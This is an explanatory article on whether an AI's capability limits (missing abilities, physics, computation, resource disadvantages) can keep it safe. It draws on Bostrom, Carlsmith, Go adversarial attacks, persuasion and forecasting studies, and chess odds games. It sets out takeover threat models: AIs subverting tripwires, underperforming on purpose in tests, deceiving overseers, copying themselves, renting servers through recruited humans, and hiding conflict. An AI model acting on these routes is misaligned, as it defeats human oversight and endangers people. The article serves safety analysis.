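# Relying on the limits of an advanced AI for safety

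## What it means to rely on an AI's limits

Relying on an AI's limits is a strategy in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. If an AI lacks an ability that every disaster requires, it cannot cause one, so its makers do not have to settle what its goals are. Much everyday safety works the same way. For example, people on dry land are safe from sharks, however aggressive the sharks are.

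A capability limit is something an AI system cannot do, or cannot do well enough, even when it tries. A chatbot that could explain how to break into a power station's network but declines has a trained habit of refusing, not a capability limit, and a clever user or another round of training may undo that habit. What an AI "wants" here means the objectives its planning and behaviour serve, whether or not it has feelings.

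Most of this literature is about the risk that humans permanently lose control to a machine. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the reasoning at length in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so a capable planner whose objectives differ from its designers' will usually have reason to acquire them, for instance by copying itself to other machines, breaking into computers or deceiving the people who check its work. Carlsmith presents this as an empirical generalisation with possible exceptions. For example, an AI that runs an electricity grid and wrongly withholds power from one town might, in principle, never consider a plan that involves seizing anything.

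### What an AI can do and what it wants

The usual answer to the danger is alignment, which means making an AI want, or reliably pursue, what its developers intend. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom adds a second approach, which is to limit what the AI can do. He calls this capability control, and he calls choosing the AI's goals motivation selection. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies compares the problem these methods address to hiring an agent to find a house. The client cannot easily tell how many houses the agent looked at or how hard the agent bargained. Engineers have much the same problem with an advanced AI, except that the AI may outthink them.

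Bostrom listed four methods of capability control, and EA Forum's *Capability control method*, a short reference entry, still lists the same four. Boxing cuts the machine off from the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting weakens the machine itself, through slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. Tripwires are tests that trigger a shutdown if the machine crosses a set threshold. Danaher says that incentives seem to overlap with motivation selection. Of the four methods, only stunting changes the machine's own abilities.

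In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best option for behaving well. That preference depends on the AI's motives, such as how much it wants power and how much it minds failing, and on whether the rogue plan would work. Option control changes the AI's options, which depend on its capabilities and environment, without changing its motives. Carlsmith made a similar point in his 2022 report with an example about people. Most people never try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. They want the money just as much in both cases, but founding the company is much harder.

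Relying on an AI's limits means relying on it lacking certain abilities. Containment is a different strategy, with its own difficulties, that restricts an AI's surroundings, such as its network access, without changing its abilities. The surroundings still matter when relying on limits, because a tool can substitute for a missing ability. For example, a system that cannot multiply can still get the right answer with a calculator. A claim that an AI cannot do something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the AI has to work with.

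Relying on an AI's limits is appealing because an AI with no real chance of taking control would not pose that danger, even if it wanted control. Motives are also hard to check, and Carlsmith counts the opacity of AI cognition among the main obstacles to all kinds of safety work. Abilities at least seem to show up in performance.

### Where limits come from

Some limits apply to every mind. No signal can travel faster than light, and no player can force a win at noughts and crosses against a competent opponent. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, allows for such limits by defining a superintelligence as something that outperforms all humans by a wide margin in every cognitive domain, or performs as well as possible where a domain leaves no room for that margin. The entry also warns against taking much comfort from these limits. A supernova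 is only finitely hot, but a flame-retardant suit is still useless inside one. And a machine that badly wanted to win at noughts and crosses might sabotage its opponent, because it would have options in the real world that the game doesn't include.

Other limits are accidents of how a system was developed. For example, the training data may have been thin in some area, or the design may handle one sort of problem badly. The next version may not have the same weakness.

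Developers can also weaken a system on purpose by keeping a dangerous subject out of its training, or by trying to delete the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. Bostrom doubted that a system weakened enough to be safe would still be worth running. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the system may gain the forbidden ability anyway, by generalising from its other abilities or inferring the missing facts from other data.

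These origins matter because they bring different problems. The laws of physics will still hold next year, but groups of humans have conquered one another under those same laws. An accidental weakness might block far more, but only for as long as it lasts. If developers build a weakness in, they know roughly where it is, but it makes the AI less useful, and a competitor may decline to do the same.

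### A missing ability and an exploitable flaw

One sort of weakness looks like a capability limit but gives much less protection. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The attacker was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it defeated KataGo by luring it into positions where a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones could be captured all at once. Human experts learned the trick and used it without a computer's help. Even when KataGo's search was increased to ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72 per cent of games.

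Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three obvious defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, but newly trained attackers got past each of them, mostly with variants of the same ring attack.

KataGo's weakness is an exploitable flaw, a specific situation in which an otherwise superior system fails and which an opponent can bring about at will. KataGo still beats anyone who does not know the trick. A missing ability limits a system whether or not anybody is watching, whereas a flaw helps only a defender who knows about it and sets up the right situation in time. Wang and colleagues could also run KataGo's network on any position they liked, and the network stayed frozen while they trained against it. A defender might not have these advantages. But the attack also worked on other Go programs with no further training, so access to the exact opponent may not always be essential.

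*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) proposes that even a superintelligence could have flaws of this kind. Casper's "Achilles heel" is a flaw that designers can implant, that persists over time, and that causes failures in niche situations with little or no harm to performance elsewhere. One of his examples is a bet in which the agent chooses between two boxes. An almost perfect predictor puts a one-dollar loss in the box it expects the agent to choose and a three-dollar gain in the other. An agent that treats the contents as fixed, ignoring that the predictor has modelled its choice, keeps taking the bet because it looks favourable, and loses a dollar almost every time.

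Arbital takes nearly the opposite view of superintelligence, holding that if a human can think of a better policy, one should doubt that the machine would follow the worse one. KataGo is modest evidence for Casper. Ordinary players can see the blunder that this superhuman program makes, but Go is one game and KataGo cannot reason about anything else. Even if Casper is right, his fourth property limits how much such a flaw can help with safety, because the flaw leaves the system's performance intact in nearly all situations, including most of those in which the system might be doing something terrible.

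### The argument and its six conditions

Suppose developers have built a system that surpasses the best humans at programming, scientific research and persuasion, but cannot stick to a plan for longer than a day. In a single day, it can find a vulnerability in a bank's software and persuade a stranger to make a foolish decision. By the next morning, it repeats steps it had finished, loses track of their purpose or starts pursuing something else.

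The one-day system is imaginary, but people who write about advanced AI do treat how capable a system is and how long it can pursue a goal as separate matters. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking and lists high capability as one precondition and the consistent pursuit of goals "over long time periods" as another. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" partly as being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and lists the ability to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks as a separate item. Listing the two separately does not prove that a real machine could have one without the other, but it does make the one-day system a fair thing to imagine.

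A day here means a calendar day. Researchers who test AI systems often report a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The two measures can differ a great deal. Amodei assumes machines that work at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, which would do ten to a hundred days of human work in one calendar day.

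With *C* standing for the missing ability (here, keeping a plan on course beyond a day), the case for safety runs as follows.

1. *Necessity.* Every plan by which the AI could cause a catastrophe needs *C*.
2. *No substitute.* The AI lacks *C*, and nothing it can reach supplies *C*.
3. *Knowledge.* The developers know that necessity and no substitute both hold.
4. *Durability.* Both go on holding, or the developers would notice a change in time to act.
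5. *Usefulness.* The system is still worth building without *C*.
6. *Coverage.* Every other powerful system has the limit too.

Therefore the AI is safe, whatever it wants.

Necessity is a claim about every plan, so one plan that could cause catastrophe without *C* would disprove it. Nobody can establish it by listing plans and ruling them out, because advanced systems may find strategies that no human could have thought of beforehand or could recognise while they are under way. Carlsmith regards this as the central difficulty in restricting an AI's options. Necessity therefore has to rest on a general reason why catastrophe requires *C*. For the one-day system, the reason would be that nobody can overthrow a civilisation in a day.

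Whether the system has a substitute for the missing ability also depends on its environment. The one-day system might keep a diary, recruit a patient human accomplice, or run as a series of copies, each reading the previous one's notes in the morning. Whether any of these would supply the missing ability is an open question, and a developer who has tested the system only without such aids has not answered it.

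Knowledge of a system's limits depends on tests. Elicitation is the effort to get a system to show the most it can do in a test. According to Carlsmith, it can fall short for ordinary reasons, such as a flawed benchmark, or because the system underperforms on purpose. When a developer writes up the evidence that a system could not cause some harm even if it tried, safety researchers call this an inability argument.

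Bostrom's list includes a device that addresses durability, called the ability tripwire. Developers test the system regularly and shut it down if it gains a new skill or if an old one improves too fast. He worried that an advanced AI might subvert the tripwire, and that developers might tire of one that kept halting their work.

A limited AI has to be useful as well as safe. A pocket calculator is safe, but it does nothing to reduce the demand for more powerful machines. The one-day system is useful because a lot of valuable work can be done in a day.

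Coverage matters because a weakness in one AI does not restrain another. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, points out that someone less careful can build an unconstrained AI that overtakes the constrained one. Capability control, like a slowdown in research, would then help for a while but not solve the problem by itself. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, since a constrained AI might help its owners reach a more stable situation before the unconstrained one arrives. If so, coverage only needs to last until something better replaces it.

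Necessity and no substitute are enough to establish the conclusion for one system at one moment, and durability extends it over time. A limit protects people equally well whether or not anyone knows about it, but it would be foolish to count on one that no one has noticed. Usefulness and coverage concern the rest of the world. Without coverage, the argument still shows that this AI is safe, but not that any other AI is.

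Because the strategy needs all six conditions to hold at once, moderate confidence in each does not justify much confidence in the strategy. Suppose someone gives each condition a 90 per cent chance of holding. If the conditions were independent, the chance of all six holding would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. They are surely not independent, and depending on how they are related, the true figure could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent.

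### The objection from definition

Carlsmith raises a difficulty that testing cannot remove, because it follows from the definition of a superintelligence as an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An ability that every catastrophic plan requires would have to be important, and if it is a cognitive ability, a system without it does not meet the definition. So nobody can make a full superintelligence safe by depriving it of a major cognitive ability. Since Carlsmith wants methods that eventually work on full superintelligence, he concludes that capability restriction can only go so far.

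Some definitions of superintelligence require an AI to outperform humans at only "nearly" all cognitive tasks, but this exception gives little reason to rely on the AI's limits for safety. Carlsmith's definition has no such exception, since he writes of "all cognitive tasks". Even where a definition allows one, a deficiency small enough to pass unnoticed in a superintelligence is unlikely to involve an ability that every catastrophe requires.

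The objection is sound, but it concerns only the definition of "superintelligence". A machine that cannot plan past tomorrow is equally dangerous whether or not people call it superintelligent. The objection does show that anyone who relies on a missing cognitive ability for safety is relying on systems that stop short of superintelligence, and on nobody building anything more capable.

Carlsmith thinks the most plausible way to solve the whole problem relies heavily on work done by less capable AIs, including narrow and specialised ones. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs are strong enough to help but too weak to overpower humanity. He considers control over capabilities clearly central for such systems.

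A system short of superintelligence can still be far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Real abilities are uneven in this way, and the one-day system is an extreme case. This unevenness gives the strategy its best hope, because it lets a machine be very useful and badly handicapped at the same time. It is also a reason for caution, because, as Carlsmith points out, an uneven AI well short of superintelligence overall might still devise strategies that humans fail to detect.

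The objection doesn't rule out limits of degree, even for a full superintelligence. An AI could be vastly better than humans at hacking and still be unable to breach a particular set of defences, especially if weaker AIs that are themselves better than humans maintain those defences. Carlsmith thinks such comparisons could matter a good deal. This kind of limit depends on the strength of the attack relative to the defence, so it can disappear if the defence gets worse, even if the AI doesn't change.

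The definition also covers only cognition, and plans depend on other things too. Amodei makes this point as an economist would, noting that an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He expects several bottlenecks of this kind to slow even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Cells take time to grow, for example, and some questions cannot be answered without more data. He also includes human constraints, such as laws and people's unwillingness to change their habits, but says an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people. A strategy meant to work whatever the AI wants cannot rely on these human constraints, because a hostile system might not obey the law. The other bottlenecks do not depend on the system's goodwill. However, Amodei expects greater intelligence to make it possible to get around most of them eventually, through faster experiments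 or new instruments that collect the missing data. He treats only some, such as the laws of physics, as absolute.

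## Limits set by physics, computation and chance

A limit set by physics or mathematics seems the most dependable kind to base safety on. It meets the conditions of durability and coverage, because no software update can remove it and no rival developer can escape it. Whether it meets the condition of necessity is doubtful, because a law of nature makes an AI safe only if every catastrophic plan would have to break that law.

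### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object at one instant, and could therefore calculate the whole future. A machine like that could plan decades ahead without meeting anything unexpected. Chaos is one of the main reasons nobody can build one. In a chaotic system, small errors in describing the present grow exponentially, so two starting states that no instrument could tell apart lead to quite different outcomes.

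A short formula gives the prediction horizon, which is how long a forecast stays useful:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

*T* is the horizon, δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, λ (the Lyapunov exponent) is the rate at which errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm. After a time *t*, the error has grown from δ to δe^(λ*t*), and *T* is the time at which it reaches Δ.

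Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. Instruments a thousand times more precise divide δ by a thousand, which adds ln(1000)/0.35, or about twenty days, to the horizon. The next thousandfold improvement also adds only twenty days. Adding a year would require instruments around 10^55 times more precise, because errors double about 180 times in a year. Long before that point, the forecaster would be measuring single atoms, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would prevent any further reduction in δ. A cleverer forecaster can design better instruments and models, but the horizon still grows only with the logarithm of precision. After about ten days, today's weather simulations do worse than a guess from the historical averages for the same place.

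The limits that chaos puts on prediction are the basis of the argument that superintelligence is not omniscience. Some tasks leave little room to improve on human ability, though people often assume otherwise. Noughts and crosses is one. Long-range prediction of a chaotic system may be another, because it is so hard that no amount of intelligence makes anyone good at it. The argument matters most for safety if human brains are chaotic too. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions, but it is not known whether a whole brain magnifies atom-sized uncertainties into different decisions. If it does, even a superintelligence could not forecast one person's choices far ahead, and precise long-term manipulation of that person would be harder.

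But averages in chaotic systems are often still predictable, although in some systems they drift unpredictably too. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next summer, but everyone knows that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, a fraudster who sends a million emails doesn't need to know which recipients will reply, only that some will.

### The cost of guessing a key

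Some questions have a definite answer that would take too much computation to find. One example is the key to a file encrypted with a 128-bit key, which is a string of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If the cipher has no weakness, an attacker can only try keys one after another, and will on average have to try half of them. A machine that tested 10^18 keys a second would need about five trillion years, several hundred times the age of the universe. Making the machine a million times faster would help as much as shortening the key by 20 bits, and the search would still take about five million years. A large quantum computer could cut the number of steps to around 2^64, but defenders can offset this by using a longer key.

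A superintelligence might be no better at searching for the key than a simple program that tries every key on the same hardware. But this assumes the cipher has no weakness. Cryptographers have attacked the standard ciphers for decades without finding a practical shortcut, and they have not proved that none exists. An attacker who wants the file also has easier options, such as copying the key from a computer that uses it, exploiting a bug in the surrounding software, or tricking an employee. The difficulty of the search blocks only one route to the file, but people can still choose to protect valuable things with encryption. Very few other defences stay equally strong however clever the attacker becomes.

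### What more thinking can buy

Chaos and hard computations limit what an AI can achieve at a given moment. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2017) tried to show that similar limits stop an AI from becoming overwhelmingly powerful in the first place. He starts from Bostrom's simple model of self-improvement, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. If the effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential, which is the "intelligence explosion" that worries Bostrom. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, perhaps because the system has already found the easy improvements, growth is linear.

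To find out how difficulty changes, Benthall looks at prediction, which he takes to be part of intelligence in any domain. He models the AI as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a prior (how likely it considers each hypothesis before seeing any evidence) and updates those probabilities as it receives data. He considers four ways such a reasoner might improve. It can update more accurately, until its updates are perfect. It can compute faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its prior by thought alone, because the prior is by definition what it believes before learning anything. It can also get better data, which has no upper bound, but only by interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that an AI would gain little from rewriting its own code unless it also had more hardware and data, and that regulators who control computing equipment and data storage may matter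 more than the people who design algorithms.

Benthall's reasoning is stronger than his conclusion. The 100 per cent limit on an exam score does not stop a student now on 30 per cent from improving a great deal. Perfect Bayesian updating takes far too much computation for most real problems, so every existing system relies on approximations and may have a lot of room to improve. The argument also covers only self-modification. An AI with an internet connection and some money can buy computing time and collect data, and Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking explains why it might try. Benthall says his argument does not decisively rule out an intelligence explosion. Even if it did, a system that improved steadily could still become dangerous, though its overseers would have more time to notice.

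Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised a more general doubt in a review of Bostrom's book. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, summarises his case. Davis points out that elephants have much bigger brains than mice but aren't superintelligent by comparison, and that squirrels are faster than turtles but have no decisive advantage over them. He argues that because nobody knows what makes Einstein cleverer than the village idiot, nobody can say how hard it would be to surpass Einstein by the same margin. He also objects that thinking faster only saves time.

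MIRI answers that saving time is exactly the worry. Bostrom calculates that hardware could in principle run at least a million times faster than a brain, which would let a community of artificial scientists do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. That gap is much larger than those in the animal comparisons. MIRI also points out that Bostrom never claimed an AI would be omnipotent. Human power over chimpanzees has many limits too, but those limits do little to help chimpanzees.

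Physics permits the millionfold speed-up, but Amodei assumes far lower speeds for real machines. MIRI concedes that some discoveries might have to wait for equipment such as a particle accelerator, however fast the scientists think. Speed also does little about the limits described above. A machine a million times faster would find a 128-bit key about as hard to break as a 108-bit key is now, and the extra speed would not by itself make any thermometer more precise. Speed helps most with work that consists largely of thinking, such as finding flaws in software, and such work can do a good deal of harm.

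### From "cannot predict everything" to "cannot defeat us"

Limits on prediction apply to people as well as to a superintelligence, so they don't show that it couldn't reliably outmanoeuvre billions of people. If an AI measures the state of the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely than its human opponents do, then in the example above it can forecast the weather twenty days further ahead than they can. This advantage can matter even if neither side can forecast a year ahead. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a brief break in the Channel weather that their German counterparts did not expect, and the D-Day landings went ahead during it.

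The same is true of limits on computation. No computer can work out perfect play from the opening position in chess, because the game has far too many possible continuations. But chess programs have beaten the best humans for two decades, because they only have to calculate better than their opponents.

An agent that keeps correcting its course also needs much less foresight than one that has to get everything right at the start, because it only has to predict events up to its next correction. A good pinball player, for example, cannot predict the ball beyond a few bounces but tries to keep it where the flippers can reach it. Chaos can even help such an agent, since small pushes have large effects, and an agent that measures well and pushes often may be able to steer the system. This works only while the agent can keep observing and acting on the system, and opponents can counteract its efforts.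 The one-day system imagined in the previous section would be bad at this kind of steering, because correcting a plan over several weeks requires remembering the plan. A lack of persistence might therefore protect people more than a lack of foresight does.

How much prediction a plan needs depends on its aim. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue against the idea that an AI would win through superior long-range strategy. Limits on prediction are a reason to doubt plans with twenty steps that must all go as intended. Destruction requires less prediction. An arsonist doesn't need to know which way the smoke will drift, and someone who releases a contagious disease doesn't need to know who will catch it on which day. An AI that wanted to take over the world and keep running it would need more foresight than one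 that only wanted to wreck it, but it could do most of the planning as it went along.

The inference therefore fails as a general argument, but a narrower version might still work. If humans are already close to the best possible performance at the skills a takeover would need, a superintelligence could be only slightly better at those skills, however capable it was in other fields.

### Forecasting and persuasion against trained humans

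Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a claim of this narrower kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They think machines can far outperform humans at only a few real-world cognitive tasks, mostly ones where speed matters, such as chess. In other tasks they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because chance plays a large part, and they think people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit these predictions are not fully precise, because they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as limited patience.

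The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, run by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others. Participants first rated their agreement with a position on a UK policy issue from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with either an AI or a human who argued for the position, without being told which. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

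Ordinary people acting as persuaders moved opinion 4.7 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved it 8.2 points more than those people did. The researchers also ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants to find naturally persuasive people, and the AI beat the best of them by 5.6 points. It beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

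Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. When the researchers estimated each study separately, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points, and its checkable factual claims fell from 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

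In the last experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

None of these results meets Narayanan and Kapoor's condition about self-interest. Changing one's mind about a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice, and many people give to charity gladly. For the same reason, their essay had already discounted an earlier test in which an AI talked people into giving up a £20 bonus. The humans in the new experiments also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, whereas the prediction allows them to use teams and tools. When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion studies again in September 2026, typically ten months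 later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had almost disappeared.

The prediction about persuasion therefore still stands, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker. If experts were already close to the limit of persuasion, a machine should not have beaten them all so clearly. Once the analysis allowed for chance, none of the 275 individual human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. The essay also treated human slowness as irrelevant to most tasks, but slowness seems to be roughly why the debaters lost. People may well resist harder when an argument threatens their savings or their safety, but nobody has tested this on a comparable scale, for ethical reasons.

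The evidence on whether AI can forecast better than humans changed within a year. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters still beat every AI model, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems level with "superforecasters", the most accurate humans in earlier tournaments, on a benchmark to which it keeps adding new questions. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which hundreds of entrants estimate the chances of coming events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also finished second and fifth, with humans third and fourth.

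These systems are mostly ordinary language models inside a program that manages their research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one that was asked to estimate the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7 per cent. Some founders of forecasting companies report large profits from betting, including one who says his AI turned $35 into about $2 million in seven months. Those claims deserve caution, because a market with many traders will produce a few very large winners by luck, and losers rarely report their results.

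The tournament results have weaknesses too. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of these companies, compares them to exhibition matches and says they do not prove that AI equals skilled humans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a weakness that matters more for safety. Most tournament questions ask whether something will happen, but a planner needs to know what will happen *if* it takes a certain step. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AIs on such conditional questions, and they did significantly worse. Experts at the institute still believe top superforecasters are ahead on these.

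Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about forecasting also still holds, because AI has matched the best humans but not meaningfully outperformed them. If they are right about irreducible error, AI should level off at about its present standard. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which the Hindustan Times article cites, suggests that it may not. The study found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Skill and effort had extended the useful horizon fivefold among humans alone, and it would be a coincidence if the best amateurs of the 2010s had reached the limit of what was possible.

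### Chess without a piece

Even a large advantage in skill might not be enough for an AI that starts with very little, because humans have the armies, factories and power stations. Chess played at odds, where the stronger player starts with a piece missing, is one way to measure how large a disadvantage skill can overcome.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, with the engine missing some of its pieces. He describes himself as a casual player with a rating of about 1100. Chess masters start at around 2200, the best humans are above 2800, and Stockfish is at about 3550. When Stockfish played without its queen, he won nine games out of ten, mostly by exchanging pieces whenever he could until his extra queen decided the game. When it played without its two bishops, he won about half. When it was missing only a rook,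 he needed around 50 games to win one. He concluded that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the EA Forum, had used ratings to estimate that a grandmaster should reliably beat the engine AlphaZero if it played without its queen.

Stockfish, however, had no training in how to play from a losing position. The volunteers behind another engine, Leela Chess Zero, built versions for this. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, describes training it on games it started a knight down against an engine imitating strong human play. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports results from games it started without a rook, and Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, posted other results in a forum thread, *GM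 Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The times below are for the whole game, plus a bonus for each move.

| Leela plays without | Time for the human | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 |
| a knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 1, 5, 2 |
| a rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | titled players in Jerusalem | 9, 5, 3 |
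| a rook | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39, 11, 9 |
| its queen | 1 minute | very strong online players | 338, 50, 58 |

Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8.5 to 0.5 to Leela in fast games that it started without a knight. In March 2026 the project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat a version that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The project estimates that a human now needs to be close to International Master strength, about 2400, to break even in fast games against Leela without its queen. titotal's rating was less than half that, but he played without a clock and against a different engine.

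Leela does this partly by exploiting human weaknesses. An article on the chess site Lichess explains that it avoids exchanges, even when this makes its position objectively worse, and steers towards unusual positions in which people lack experience. titotal wanted the opposite from Stockfish. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares playing against Leela to playing while tired, with one blunder after another. In Jerusalem, players who started a rook ahead won only when their accuracy, as scored by Stockfish, was at least 97 per cent.

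The humans do much better when they have time to think. Benjamin won his match at an hour a game, while Leela moved almost instantly. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that with long thinking times a strong grandmaster is an even match for Leela playing without a knight, and an International Master for Leela playing without a rook. So an extra piece can still outweigh superhuman skill, but it takes a more valuable piece, a better player or a slower game than people thought a few years ago. Anyone who had used the Stockfish results to choose a safe advantage would have chosen one that was too small.

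Chess leaves out a great deal as a model of a conflict with an AI. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and nobody can invent a new piece or persuade an opposing piece to switch sides. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the cleverer side in a real conflict. He also expects that if people catch a rogue AI early, its disadvantage would be far greater than a missing queen, because it would face the world's armed forces while relying on humans for its electricity. But people might not catch it early. An AI that was losing on resources would have every reason to hide the conflict from its opponents, whereas chess players both know from the first move that they are playing.

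In a real conflict, no rule would stop people from using weaker AIs that they trusted. The organisers of the Leela matches had to forbid players to consult an engine, because an ordinary program with an extra knight or rook would easily beat Leela. With such help, people's material advantage would count for much more, provided that the AIs were actually on their side.

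## Whether one missing ability blocks every dangerous plan

An AI that set out to take power or do enormous damage could go about it in many ways. A missing ability makes that AI safe only if every one of those ways requires the ability (necessity) and the AI cannot make up for the lack by other means (no substitute).

### Many routes to catastrophe

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers", the skills that would most help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, summarises his claim that an AI could use some skills to gain others. For example, a socially inept AI that excelled at AI research might build social skills for itself. A developer who finds that a system is bad at persuasion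 has therefore learned little about its safety if the system is very good at designing AI.

Sotala (2018) points out in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that an AI may not need all six. He calls the abilities that are enough for a takeover or major damage "crucial capabilities", and he concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI could have one of these and be unimpressive at everything else, so people watching for a superintelligence might overlook it. The chapter his post introduces, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, says such capabilities could appear anywhere between near-term "narrow" AI and full superintelligence. Some disasters don't require unusual intelligence at all, since anyone in control of a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

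Sotala also counts smaller advantages as dangerous. Bostrom wrote about a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. Sotala adds a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten a catastrophe with ten million deaths or more. An AI might attack with only a slim chance of winning if it expected a rival AI to act first. A limit that makes a takeover likely to fail may therefore not prevent the attempt, and a failed attempt could still kill millions.

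An AI could also come to act freely in several ways. It might escape, or it might stay officially confined as an adviser whose advice nobody dares to ignore. Its makers might release it for profit, out of desperation, or because they are confident that the limits of its abilities will keep it from doing harm.

AIs may not even need superhuman intelligence to defeat humanity. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs about as capable as people could do it by outnumbering us. He assumes that training the first such AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. They would outnumber the United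 States armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1 and would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky adapted these rough inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power, there would be about 30 million copies, still a very large workforce. He expects the copies to multiply further by earning money and renting more hardware. They could recruit people through payment, deception or threats, and have those people rent property and servers in their own names, so the authorities would struggle to tell whose machines they were.

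But Karnofsky's copies can do anything that a person working remotely can do, so his argument does not show what would happen if they lacked one of those abilities. If a system cannot do something, 300 million copies of it cannot do it either, unless together they find a way around the problem.

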